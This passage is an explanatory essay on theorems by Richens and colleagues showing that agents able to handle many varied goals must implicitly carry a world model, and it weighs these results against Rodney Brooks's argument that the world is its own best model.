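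The agent may not have access to the information either. A robot that always bets correctly on the door might be unable to report the 70% figure or use it for goals outside its range. If somebody oils the door, the rule may have no separate number to correct. An engineer could extract the model, correct the number and plan with the result, but that would mean going back to calculation.

Extraction also takes a lot of work. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions. With 25 attempts per goal, the tester needs about five questions to find each switching point, so about 10,000 in all. Richens and colleagues hope people will eventually extract models from capable AI systems to check the systems' plans, but they acknowledge that this will need methods that scale better.

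To show that a rule uses a model, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as they did when they found look-ahead in chess networks. The theorem supports looking there, because any information in a network's actions must also be present in the internal activity that produces them.

### How much the required competence assumes

The goals in the proof are nearly questions about probabilities. An agent that can always tell whether a door is more likely than not to open more than seven times in ten tries knows, almost by definition, roughly how often the door opens. Few designers train agents on such goals. The theorem doesn't show whether a robot that is good at cleaning kitchens would also be good at goals like these, which is an empirical question.

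For each transition, Richens and colleagues' proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and they think many other sets would also work. Cifuentes's runs of successes and failures are one example. But all of these goals involve repeating the same action and counting the results, so it remains open how much ordinary tasks reveal about an agent's world model.

These theorems do not apply to a rule for one goal in one setting. The two-entry umbrella rule has fixed losses and a fixed climate, the thermostat maintains one temperature with one heater, and a chess network always plays to win under the same rules. Such a system may still have learned a model, but none of the theorems implies that it must have.

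People often train a rule without a model because modelling a complicated environment is hard. Richens and colleagues conclude that this doesn't avoid the difficulty if the rule must handle long and varied goals, since such a rule carries the same information as an accurate model and so must be at least as hard to learn. They take this as a reason to build agents with explicit models, but that doesn't quite follow. Training directly on tasks might still be the easiest way to acquire the information, even if the information ends up in a less convenient form.

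### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and that agents can produce all intelligent behaviour by perceiving and acting in a continuous loop, without learning explicit representations. They acknowledge that agents trained without a model have since handled a wide range of tasks, which seemed to support his view.

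The theorems don't refute the claim about explicit representations, because the model they recover may be only implicit in the agent's choices. Much of the behaviour in the proofs is the kind Brooks had in mind. The agent can get back to the door by checking where it is at each step and taking the next action towards the door. In Cifuentes's version it can just wander about. It needs to know the probabilities only for its first action, when it has to commit itself before it has pushed the door.

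If the agent could push the door a few dozen times before raising an arm, it could start out knowing nothing about the door and still choose well. Brooks's approach therefore works best where an agent can act, see what happens and correct its mistakes before they do much harm. It fails where the agent has to choose between long courses of action in advance, or where it may get no chance to correct its first mistake. Richens and colleagues similarly expect that agents in environments nobody can model well beforehand will have to do some of their learning as they act.
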